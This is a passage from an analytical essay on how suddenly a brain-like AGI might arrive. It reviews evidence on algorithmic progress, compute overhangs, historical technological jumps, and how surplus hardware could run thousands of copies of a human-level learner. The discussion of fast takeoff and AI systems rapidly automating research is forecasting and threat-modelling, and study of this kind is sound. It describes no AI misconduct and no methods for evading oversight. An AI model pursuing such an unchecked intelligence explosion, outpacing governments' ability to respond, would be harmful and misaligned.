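A rate of threefold or tenfold a year suggests a stream of new ideas that would each save the same proportion of compute on a small computer as on a large one. The best experimental evidence points elsewhere. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the progress that Ho and colleagues had measured. They give its total as about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To trace its sources, they trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. They expressed the value of each as a compute-equivalent gain, f, which can vary with the amount of compute, C:

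performance of old method with C FLOP = performance of new method with C / f(C) FLOP

Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7, but a model with all the changes gained only 7.9, because the improvements partly overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three things they had not tested:

7.9 (tested changes) × 2 (network design) × 3 (better data) × 1.6 (splitting text into tokens) ≈ 76

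That left a factor of about 290 unexplained. To explain it, they compared two kinds of network at several sizes. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. Google researchers introduced the Transformer that year, and nearly all language models now use it. It lets each token draw directly on the others. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend gives about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023.

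Another gain that depends on scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. Two years later, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that the amount of training data should grow just as fast. The two recipes work about equally well at 10^20 FLOP but diverge at larger scales. With this correction, Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct much of the total for 2023:

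352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of this gain. The remaining factor of 6.5 in the 22,000 might come from better data or from innovations that the study did not test.

If they are right, much of the measured progress in algorithms came from one or two old ideas whose benefits grew as developers bought more hardware. In their example, a developer uses the same modern design every year and only enlarges the model. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

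This distinction matters because the overhang argument is about what better algorithms can do with a fixed amount of hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the two cases using figures from an earlier version of the same study. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but it would have improved only 155-fold if every run had been held at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of that smaller improvement would have come from the Transformer.

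The reconstruction is still uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs on less than 10^17 FLOP and extended the trend by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in its slope would change the totals considerably. Ho considers the extrapolation extremely ambitious, though he accepts that both scale and better data probably explain a large part of past progress. Forethought points to an error whose correction would strengthen the conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a twofold gain to "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token, but other studies put the gain at 7-fold to 20-fold, and it also seems to grow with scale.

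*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that capability equals the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute. It then considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only when developers have enough compute to exploit them. A sudden leap in algorithms would then achieve little until someone built more hardware, which is the opposite of a hardware overhang. But if a brain-like learner needs only about 10^24 FLOP, developers already have the hardware to exploit it.

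Some recent progress does look like more ability from less hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes DeepSeek-V3, a leading model from a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips. The model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Yet the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale.

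### How close existing methods are to their limit

Byrnes draws on the same experiments in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes the rest of what people call algorithmic progress to better data, methods that let models handle longer texts, new kinds of training whose benefits are hard to express as efficiency gains, and careful engineering for particular chips. The gains from this engineering are limited because a chip cannot exceed its peak speed. A commenter lists large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that used between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed, with no strong upward trend. Engineers seem to have worked hard just to keep that percentage from falling as clusters grew.

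As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, for about $73 in computing costs. GPT-2 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests one way the saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

The breakdown is a guess, which he offers only to show that his account is consistent with the total. If it is roughly right, the learning algorithm improved fivefold in seven years, and carefully chosen text reduced the computation needed by a larger factor. A machine that learned from its own experience would benefit much less from well-chosen text.

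Byrnes stresses that he has never trained a language model, and several commenters think his estimate is too low. One lists more than a dozen recent innovations that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, though a member of their team replies that most fall outside the period they studied. The same commenter notes that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense using about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes answers that Gopher trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so the difference may come more from data than from algorithms.

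The numbers matter to Byrnes because they bear on an older dispute. Some people think researchers who adopt an approach soon get close to the best it can do with the available hardware and data. Others expect thousands of person-years of further work to yield improvements of several orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the evidence from language models supports quick convergence, but he calls that evidence weak. If he is right, refining present methods will not reduce training to a human lifetime's worth of computation, and a saving that large would have to come from a different kind of algorithm. Quick convergence is also part of his case for a sudden arrival.

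### Could researchers have found the gains on small machines?

Finding better algorithms also takes computation. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the training compute used for the experiments in the original paper and, where he could, the speed of the hardware they ran on. The table converts some of his figures into lifetimes of 10^24 FLOP and H100 chips.

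| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Human lifetimes | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.00004 | 0.1 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute the Transformer's main step | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 0.0006 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 10^23 | 0.1 | not known |
| Training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 4 × 10^23 | 0.4 | not known |
| PTD-P, a way to divide training among thousands of chips | 2021 | negligible | almost none | 480 |

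The Transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight GPUs. One H100 at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them in about 28 hours. So the most valuable innovation of the period came from very little computation. Its advantage over the LSTM would have been visible with far less, since the gain is 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP, which takes an H100 a few seconds.

The Chinchilla correction, by contrast, made little difference at the scale where OpenAI had done its tests, and DeepMind needed about 2,500 times as much compute as the Transformer's inventors to establish it. An innovation that helps only at large scale is hard to recognise on a small machine, and some useful ones may make small models worse. Ho cites Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many other ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones.

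Barnett asked which of the 36 innovations on his list researchers could still have developed with limited computing. A limit equal to the compute that trained GPT-2 would have ruled out about half, and so would a limit of eight H100s. The two limits rule out different innovations, so together they would have ruled out more than half. Nine of the 36 took almost no training compute, but several of those needed large clusters because their purpose was to make many chips work together.

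Barnett's figures probably overstate the effect of a limit on hardware, since researchers with less of it would have designed smaller experiments. But the figures leave out failed attempts, earlier work that the successful papers built on, later tests at full scale, and secret methods at the leading companies. The compute behind a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, faster than chips have become cheaper. If that continues, Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation, among those that take a significant amount of compute, would take 10^24 FLOP, as much computation as a human lifetime.

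Chess programs and language models both improved smoothly, but a single design change accounts for 72% of the language-model gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for 2023. The benefit of that change arrived over several years as hardware grew. The Transformer's gain in 2017 was about 77-fold, less than a thousandth of the 100,000-fold gap that MacAskill and Moorhouse project between language models and people. A brain-like algorithm that closed such a gap at once would have no precedent in these records.

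Whether a small group could discover the algorithm depends on how large an experiment must be to show its advantage. At $3 per chip-hour, an experiment with a hundredth of a lifetime's computation would cost about $20,000, which a university laboratory could afford many times over. That would be enough if the algorithm, like the Transformer, outperformed its rivals even in tiny versions. If it worked only at full size, each attempt would cost about $2 million on the central estimate, and a hundred failures would cost $200 million, which a large AI company could afford but few universities could.

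## Would such an algorithm arrive suddenly?

Whether a brain-like algorithm would arrive suddenly depends mostly on what its unfinished versions could do. Byrnes expects it to stay obscure until very late. Paul Christiano argues that weaker versions of a powerful AI change the world before the powerful version does.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates how far a new kind of AI has to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. It stops seeming irrelevant once it does something impressive that points towards AGI, such as helping with AI research or opening up a large new market. Before that, he expects it to have about the standing of probabilistic programming, a niche approach to AI with some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses. His argument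 has five steps:

1. Language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but limits how far they can go beyond what people already know.
2. A brain-like learner does not imitate in this way. It has to work its way up to human understanding from nothing.
3. Because language models can already do so much, few people will pay attention to the new learner until it can do things that language models cannot.
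4. Any obstacle that could keep the learner from becoming superintelligent would also have kept it from getting that far.
5. So very little work remains by the time people notice it.

Byrnes estimates that the remaining work would take 0 to 30 person-years, spread over zero to two years. The upper end is equivalent to 15 people working for two years. He says the same gap takes millions of person-years in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes continued development of language models. At the low end of his estimate, a single training run would turn an algorithm that almost nobody cares about into a superintelligence.

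These figures look inconsistent with his 2021 estimate that engineers would need three to six years to make the algorithm fast and reliable. They differ partly because he starts counting at a different point. He now expects researchers to make the easy gains in speed while the algorithm still seems irrelevant, because nobody would wait a year for a training run if a few months of engineering could shorten it to weeks.

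In terms of Bostrom's ratio, Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be so low that an ordinary research effort would be enough for a fast takeoff. His argument does not depend on AI systems improving themselves, which many people who expect a fast takeoff think will cause it. Self-improvement could shorten the period further, but he thinks that by the time an AI was excellent at AI research, it would be excellent at everything else too. This follows if only 30 person-years of work remain, since human researchers could do that much themselves. However, the whole conclusion depends on the 30 person-year figure, which is a guess.

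Byrnes bases the guess mainly on what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". A person learning to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within hours, without anyone running a research project first. He expects one AGI design to learn new jobs in the same way, so developers would not have to add skills one at a time. A commenter replies that a simple core can still take a long time to develop. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet those models took many years of research.

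### The comparison with AlphaZero

Byrnes compares a brain-like learner to AlphaZero, which began with random play. He argues that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human was hard, but making it strongly superhuman then took very little extra work. AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor for Go, supports him on this point, because it went from strong human play to superhuman play with more training and no new idea from the researchers. According to the same commenter's reading of DeepMind's results, one version reached the level of roughly the thousandth-best human player after 15 hours of training and was somewhat better than the best after 40.

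The program did need more computation. The commenter estimates that each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's compute raised its play by two to four standard deviations of human ability. Going from a skilled player to one far better than any human, a distance of 5.5 standard deviations, would then take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. He expects slower gains from general AI systems, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase once they match the best people. If that rate held over the same distance:

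5.5 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 4.6 factors of ten ≈ 40,000 times as much compute

The central estimate of the overhang, a factor of 500, would cover the whole climb at AlphaZero's rate, but only a little over half of the factors of ten needed at the slower rate. The speed of the last stretch therefore depends on how much ability improves with more compute, and a board game with exact rules and unlimited practice is a poor guide to that.

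AlphaZero gives less support to the claim that an unfinished learner looks irrelevant, because even a mediocre Go program plays Go, and anyone can measure its progress. Similarly, a machine that learned to talk from a small child's experience would be little use to an office that already had language models, but it would astonish specialists. Investors would probably notice too, since they already fund companies such as Flapping Airplanes.

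People might not have long to react. If a learner went through 18 years of development at an even pace in a two-week training run, it would go from the level of a six-year-old to that of an 18-year-old in about nine days. Any useful warning would have to come from earlier runs that ended before the learner reached that level.

### A slightly worse version comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anybody builds the very powerful one, because the worse version is easier to make. Christiano thinks this earlier AI would already transform the world. He therefore predicts that the world economy will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now, so even what Christiano calls a "slow" takeoff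 would be the fastest economic change in history.

Human evolution is an objection to the view that AI will improve gradually. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, and that traits can change abruptly when they aren't being optimised. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to improve more smoothly.

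In his response to the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful AI will have precursors, but denies that their effects must be nearly as large. An AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, for example, it was almost finished but could not yet sustain one. Yudkowsky argues that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the chimpanzee case shows that a small change in a brain's design can add many abilities at once.

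I think Yudkowsky is right that such designs exist, but that does not show that engineers will reach one in a single step. Another commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* argues against a single step by pointing to evolution. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. If it has 20 parts, researchers might build a weak AGI with a few and then work for years on the rest. Someone else replies that researchers may find the parts in a different order. Engineers who copied a finished steam engine piece by piece might have a machine that did nothing until they added the last piece, even though its inventors had improved it gradually.

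Byrnes grants that partial versions of the algorithm would do something, but expects them to do only what language models can already do. He challenges those who expect gradual progress to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive work yet keep it from becoming superintelligent during hundreds of person-years of experiments. He cannot think of one. If researchers got stuck on a detail, he expects they could look it up in the 100,000 papers about the brain, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang".

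The commenter who discussed AlphaZero names efficiency as a bottleneck. He expects the first expert-level versions to be about 1,000 times less efficient than a brain, and thinks closing that gap will take a while. In a reply added to his essay in July 2026, Byrnes attributes any long series of efficiency gains in language models to their reliance on data and compute, which he thinks a brain-like AGI would not share. His reply assumes that the first working version would already be efficient.

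The overhang makes the efficiency argument stronger. Companies can already afford a run of 500 lifetimes, so they could train a version 500 times less efficient than a brain. If crude versions work when given enough compute, a company with a large cluster could reach human level years before anyone could with ten chips. A large overhang therefore makes a surprise from a small group less likely, unless the missing idea is one that no amount of compute can replace.

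### How often technologies jump

History gives a rough idea of how unusual a sudden arrival would be. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for abrupt jumps in 38 technological trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If a new device raises it to 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

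Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years' progress. Twelve, or 32%, had a jump of more than a century's progress that clearly broke with the earlier trend. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat 32% as a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately surveyed 50 technologies and counted 12 with "big" discontinuities. It includes a guess that about four of the 50, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

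Ten events caused all the clear jumps of more than a century. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each of them and suggests possible causes:

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
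| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A lasting cable after the first had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Unusual military demand |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | New design theory at a very busy crossing |
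| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and enormous spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of military delivery | About 500 | A missile must be very fast to fly that far |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | A new class of materials |

The transatlantic flight is the closest match to Byrnes's argument. Aircraft improved steadily from 1903, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were around four times as fast as the best liners. Someone following the range and speed of aircraft could have seen the jump coming, though the Atlantic record alone gave no warning. The equivalent for a brain-like learner would be to track how efficiently small programs learn, for example with the Atari 100k benchmark, instead of waiting for one that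 can do a job.

Other results count against him. Most of the large jumps were in a single feature of a product, such as its size or speed. Of the 16 trends of that kind, 11 had a jump of more than a century, compared with none of the six that measured how well a product did its main job. The first transatlantic telegraph shows the difference. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AGI is by definition good at nearly everything, which makes it more like the six smooth trends, though six is a small sample.

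The survey included two trends in AI, the chess ratings discussed earlier and accuracy in recognising images, and neither contained a jump equal to ten years or more of progress. The 2012 neural network AlexNet made important progress in recognising images but was only a few years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts had just two earlier years of competition results to compare it with. Ten years is also a high threshold in a field that moves this quickly, and a jump of three or four years could still take the world by surprise.

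Technologies that jumped often progressed faster afterwards. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a sudden advance in learning would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

Few of these inventions received as much effort as AI does now. Byrnes lists good ideas that people could have had many years earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, but no industry was spending billions of dollars to find them. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is better. Whoever proves it will win $1 million and lasting fame, and the proof may be elegant, yet nobody has found it. A large reward does not guarantee that people quickly find a simple answer. Judging by the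 historical record, a sudden arrival would be unusual but not far-fetched, and the record does not support a figure as specific as two years.

### A discovery without a runway

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask when a government could finish AGI within a few years by spending as much as the United States spent on the atomic bomb. They call this period the "runway". No amount of money would have produced a bomb in 1935, because physicists did not know enough to divide the problem into parts for engineers to work on. By 1942 they did. Levin and Maas think AI research will probably reach a similar point, but they also describe a future with no runway, in which hardware and software keep improving without a clear route to AGI until one discovery in mathematics, neuroscience or computer science suddenly makes it possible with existing technology.

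Levin and Maas would be surprised if such an algorithm arrived suddenly, because the projects they consider most comparable, including the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project, all required large-scale engineering. But they chose famous megaprojects, and a list of those would leave out any discovery that needed little engineering. They also noted that no AI laboratory in 2020 had multibillion-dollar annual funding, which suggested that investors did not yet see a clear path to AGI. Companies now spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres, which by the same reasoning suggests that investors think they see one. A new learning algorithm might therefore appear during a huge effort to reach AGI by other means.

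A runway would not rule out a sudden jump either. The Manhattan Project, which Levin and Maas use as their model, produced the atomic bomb, the largest jump since 1900 in AI Impacts' survey.

### A small group finds the whole algorithm

A brain-like algorithm would arrive most suddenly if a small group found all of it. If the first human-level learner needed only a lifetime's worth of computation, almost all of the overhang would still be unused, and anyone with a large cluster could use it as soon as they had the code.

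This changes if the first working version is less efficient. At 100 times a lifetime's computation, the group would need a wealthy backer, and most of the overhang would appear later, as researchers made the algorithm more efficient. At 1,000 times, a small group could not pay for the training on its own.

Byrnes doubts that the developers would release early versions. He argues that because training would be cheap, they wouldn't need revenue quickly, and their engineers would do more good improving the current model than preparing it for customers. They might also have safety or ethical concerns. This is plausible, and Safe Superintelligence has been similarly secretive. But a group can keep a product from the public and still reveal a lot to investors, recruits and rivals.

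### Laboratories add continual learning to language models

The largest AI companies might develop such an algorithm gradually. A language model's parameters usually stop changing when its training ends, so it can use notes about a new task but does not learn the task as an employee would. A system capable of continual learning keeps learning while it works. A company might first build a model that learns reliably from a day's work, then one that learns from a month's, and eventually one that can master a new profession.

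Each step would be worth money, so companies would apply it at once on their largest clusters. Suppose the first human-level system of this kind needed all 5 × 10^26 FLOP of the largest known run. If its efficiency then improved by three to ten times a year, the range of the lower estimates for language models, the computation needed would fall to that of a human lifetime in about three to six years. The 500-fold improvement would therefore happen gradually and in public view.

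Byrnes doubts that developers could combine the two kinds of AI. He thinks the cortex holds the crucial algorithm, and that AI researchers already know about any other parts of the brain that would help a language model. He also thinks imitation would get in the way. For example, if Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means, and a reflex to repeat his words would hinder her. His critic replies that the new learner could gain a great deal from human data, much as language models do, and that developers would use that data to get results sooner.

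Byrnes suggests that the new learner may overtake language models the way AlphaGo overtook older Go programs. The critic points out that this analogy favours gradual change. Older Go programs were already good, so by analogy language models would be doing a large share of human work by the time the new learner overtook them. Overtaking them would also take a year or two and vast computing resources, not a few chips in a basement.

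Even this route could end in a sudden gain. Levin and Maas imagine a discovery that takes very little to implement and unlocks latent abilities in existing systems. If continual learning worked like that, a company could add it to a trained model that already has an enormous store of knowledge. The companies with the best models would then benefit first, whereas Byrnes's learner starts with random settings and doesn't build on those models.

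### AI systems find the algorithm

AI systems might also discover the algorithm themselves. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, in which AI takes over research in stages. Early systems speed up research a little, better ones help with tasks such as choosing a model's settings, and nearly human-level ones do most of the research. Progress accelerates throughout, without any single decisive insight.

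In 2025, Byrnes compared language models to search engines and programming libraries, and he expected them never to become independent researchers. Even then, his followers on X rated them in a poll as a bigger help to programmers than code editors. AI companies now have their models write code and run experiments, so the comparison already seems to understate what the models do. But the share of the work that AI does is weak evidence on whether it could find the algorithm, because a system could write nearly all of a laboratory's code without having an original idea about learning. A better test would be whether AI systems can propose a new learning method that beats the best human designs and still works at a larger scale.

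Automated researchers would have enough hardware to search very widely for such an algorithm if its advantage shows up in small tests, but not if it shows up only at full scale. The computation used to train Grok 4 would be enough for about 12 million rounds of experiments as large as those behind the Transformer, but for only 500 rounds that each used a human lifetime's worth of computation.

If AI systems found the algorithm after making existing methods more efficient, they would already have used much of the overhang. The final stage could still be fast. Three tenfold improvements in efficiency would take three years at Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, but less than four months if automation made research ten times faster. Each version could be only modestly better than the last, as Christiano expects, but the whole sequence could happen too quickly for governments or most companies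 to respond.

Byrnes says he is not sure he would care if language models found the algorithm. He considers the period before the discovery a lesser problem that most safety researchers already work on. But AI systems able to make such a discovery would probably have changed science and the economy first, so the world would be very different from the one he expects.

### The world it would arrive in

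Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away from 2025. He expects the world to be much like today's when it appears, except that chips will be better and people will take language models for granted. This expectation depends on his belief that language models will never reach superintelligence, which he asserts but does not argue for in the essay.

Hardware will keep improving in the meantime. If the capacity of the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold in five years, raising the overhang at the central estimate from a factor of 500 to nearly 200,000. Experiments would also become cheaper. One commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps a lifetime's worth, currently costs roughly $200,000 and expects the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years. Partly for this reason, he gives AGI a 20% chance of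 arriving within a decade even if progress on language models stalls.

Companies will keep buying hardware at that rate only if present kinds of AI keep earning more. So the overhang would be largest in the cases where AI had already changed the world most before the algorithm arrived. If language models stalled, the world would look more like the one Byrnes describes, but investors would probably spend less on data centres and the overhang would grow more slowly.

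Better language models also raise the standard that a new learner must meet before people take it seriously. If these models came to match human experts in most fields, a brain-like learner would seem irrelevant until it was better than experts, and it might become superintelligent soon afterwards. Byrnes's two-year estimate could be correct, but the advance over the best existing AI would be much smaller than he has in mind.

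## What would the surplus hardware do once the algorithm worked?

Surplus hardware could turn one human-level learner into a large workforce within hours, because computers can copy a trained system exactly. The size of the workforce would depend on how much hardware was available. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg based an argument about the speed of takeoff on this point, and Sandberg summarised it in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

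Suppose researchers know how to build a human-level AI but have to wait for a machine that can run it. The first project to succeed will then use about the largest machine it can afford, which leaves almost no room for a second copy. After that, the number of copies grows only as fast as the hardware does. If the largest data centres kept doubling every seven months, one copy would become about 380 in five years.

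If software is the last thing missing, hardware keeps improving past the level human-level AI needs. Once somebody finds the algorithm, existing machines can immediately run many copies of it, or faster or larger versions. Shulman and Sandberg conclude that human-level AI would arrive gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late. Sandberg adds that it seems hard to argue coherently that it would arrive both late and gradually.

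Their argument leaves out partial versions of the algorithm, which could use much of the hardware before anyone reached human level. It also considers only the hardware needed to run an AI, although the hardware used to train a present-day system can afterwards run many copies of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that this would probably be hundreds of thousands of copies for a leading model of the time, each producing about ten words a second. So even if an AI had to wait for hardware, many copies of it could be running soon after it was trained.

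In his Open Philanthropy report on AI takeoff speeds, Tom Davidson argues that if AGI is easy to train, the largest training runs will still be using a small share of the world's chips when AI starts to have large effects, and companies can then progress quickly by raising that share. Davidson assumes that developers reach AGI by improving known methods, so his model applies to a brain-like algorithm only by analogy.

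### Counting the copies

The size of the workforce follows from the length of the training run. Let L be the amount of experience the learner needs, about 10^9 seconds, and T the time a cluster takes to get through it:

T = running compute of one copy × L ÷ cluster's FLOP/s

number of copies = cluster's FLOP/s ÷ running compute of one copy = L ÷ T

training in two weeks: 10^9 ÷ (1.2 × 10^6) ≈ 800 copies

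training in 3.5 hours: 10^9 ÷ 12,500 = 80,000 copies

A cluster that gets through 30 years of experience in two weeks works about 800 times faster than a person, so it could instead run 800 learners at human speed. On the central estimate of the brain's computation, each learner would need two or three H100s and cost about $7.50 an hour at $3 per chip-hour. It could work around the clock, about four times the hours of a 40-hour week.

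The formula assumes that the work divides perfectly among the chips and that a learner needs as much computation to act as to learn. The second assumption fits a brain, which does both at once. A language model needs about three times as much arithmetic to learn from a piece of text as to process it, so the same hardware might run three times as many copies if they could stop learning. Copies that keep learning separately need more memory, because each has to store what it alone has learned.

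The number of copies is as uncertain as the brain's FLOP/s. The table's figures are for chips running at 40% of their peak speed, and the last column covers the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts as sold through 2025.

| Running compute of one copy | 200,000 H100s | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | All AI chips sold through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s (low) | 8 million | 60 million | 800 million |
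| 10^15 FLOP/s (central) | 80,000 | 600,000 | 8 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s (high) | 800 | 6,000 | 80,000 |

On the central estimate, all those chips together would run about one copy for every thousand people alive. That would be a large addition to the world's scientists, but AIs would still be far from outnumbering humanity. To run that many copies, owners would also have to take the chips away from other work.

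An inefficient learner could still provide a large workforce, depending on why it is inefficient. Suppose the first human-level learner takes 500 lifetimes of computation to train, as much as Grok 4 took, and a cluster does it in three months. If the learner needs 500 times as much arithmetic as a brain for each second of thought, the same cluster can then run only about 130 copies. If it needs only as much arithmetic per second as a brain, but 500 lifetimes of experience, the cluster can run about 63,000. Existing deep networks are closer to the second case, since they need much more experience than people do.

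The number of copies a cluster could run after training is the ratio of training compute to a year's running compute, divided by the length of the training run in years. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives a ratio of about 20 for a brain and, on Holden Karnofsky's estimate, several hundred million for AI. After three months of training, a cluster could run about 80 copies of a learner with the brain's ratio, but more than a billion copies of one with a ratio of 300 million.

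Karnofsky's ratio gives so many copies because it implies an enormous training cluster. If each copy ran at 10^15 FLOP/s, training the model in three months would take about three billion H100s, more than anyone has. A brain-like learner would therefore have fewer copies relative to the hardware that trained it. But training it would take only a small part of the hardware that already exists, so its owner could run more copies by renting more hardware. Retraining would also take little compute, which matters if the copies work on improving the algorithm.

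### More copies, faster thought or a larger mind

The easiest use of the surplus is to run more copies of the AI, since the owner only has to duplicate a file and start it on more machines. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the history of computer chips, where keeping up the historical rate of improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. People need years to train as researchers, whereas a company could have 18 times as many AIs doing research within hours by moving chips from other tasks.

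But 80,000 copies of one researcher may achieve much less than 80,000 different people. They have the same knowledge and habits, so many may try the same idea or make the same mistake. As an illustration, if a research group's output grew only with the square root of its size, 80,000 copies would do the work of about 280 independent researchers. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a group of identical systems can gain from specialising as human groups do. Such a group would have some advantages in coordination, because its members could exchange information much faster than people can and might need fewer layers of management.

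Greater numbers also cannot always make up for lower ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recounts that in 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against "the world", a team in which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted.

Sandberg's explanation of why software might be late is another reason to doubt the value of running many copies. He thought AI research had serial bottlenecks, steps that must happen one after another. An experiment has to end before anyone can build on its result, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten. If these bottlenecks delayed the algorithm, they would also slow the copies' research.

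One use for the surplus hardware is faster thought. Hardware that runs 80,000 copies of an AI researcher at human speed could instead run 1,000 copies at 80 times human speed, if each copy's computation can be split efficiently across more hardware. Each copy would then do ten years of thinking in about 46 days. An ordinary data-centre network could carry signals fast enough to support this.

The gain shrinks quickly if researchers have to wait for anything that does not speed up with them. Suppose a tenth of a project's time goes to experiments of fixed length, and the rest is thinking:

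speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 80) ≈ 9

An 80-fold increase in the speed of thought therefore makes the project only nine times faster. If experiments take up half the time, the project becomes about twice as fast, and speeding up thought further would help little.

The owner could also use the surplus to run a larger mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet the best in some fields can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. A moderately larger or better-educated learner might therefore achieve more than many copies of an ordinary one. But nobody knows how a brain-like learner's ability would grow with its size.

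If a learner ten times as large also needed ten times the experience, training it would take 100 lifetimes of computation. That is a fifth of what Grok 4's training used, so several companies could do it. But it would take longer than copying a trained learner, because the larger one would have to start from the beginning. At 80 times human speed, ten lifetimes of experience would take almost four years, unless many copies could share the learning.

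#### Learning from one another's experience

People can pass on what they know only by explaining or demonstrating it. Identical AI systems could directly share the changes that experience makes to their internal settings, much as chips already pool their adjustments when they train a neural network together. If this worked for a brain-like learner, 80,000 copies could gather 80,000 years of experience in a year, or about 2,500 lifetimes, and every copy could have all of it.

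Combining copies by averaging their connections may not work with a brain-like algorithm. Once two copies have learned different things, the same connection may have a different role in each, so averaging could damage both. The copies could still exchange recordings of what they saw and did, but Genewein and colleagues point out that recordings of someone else's actions can lack the causal information a learner needs to make its own decisions.

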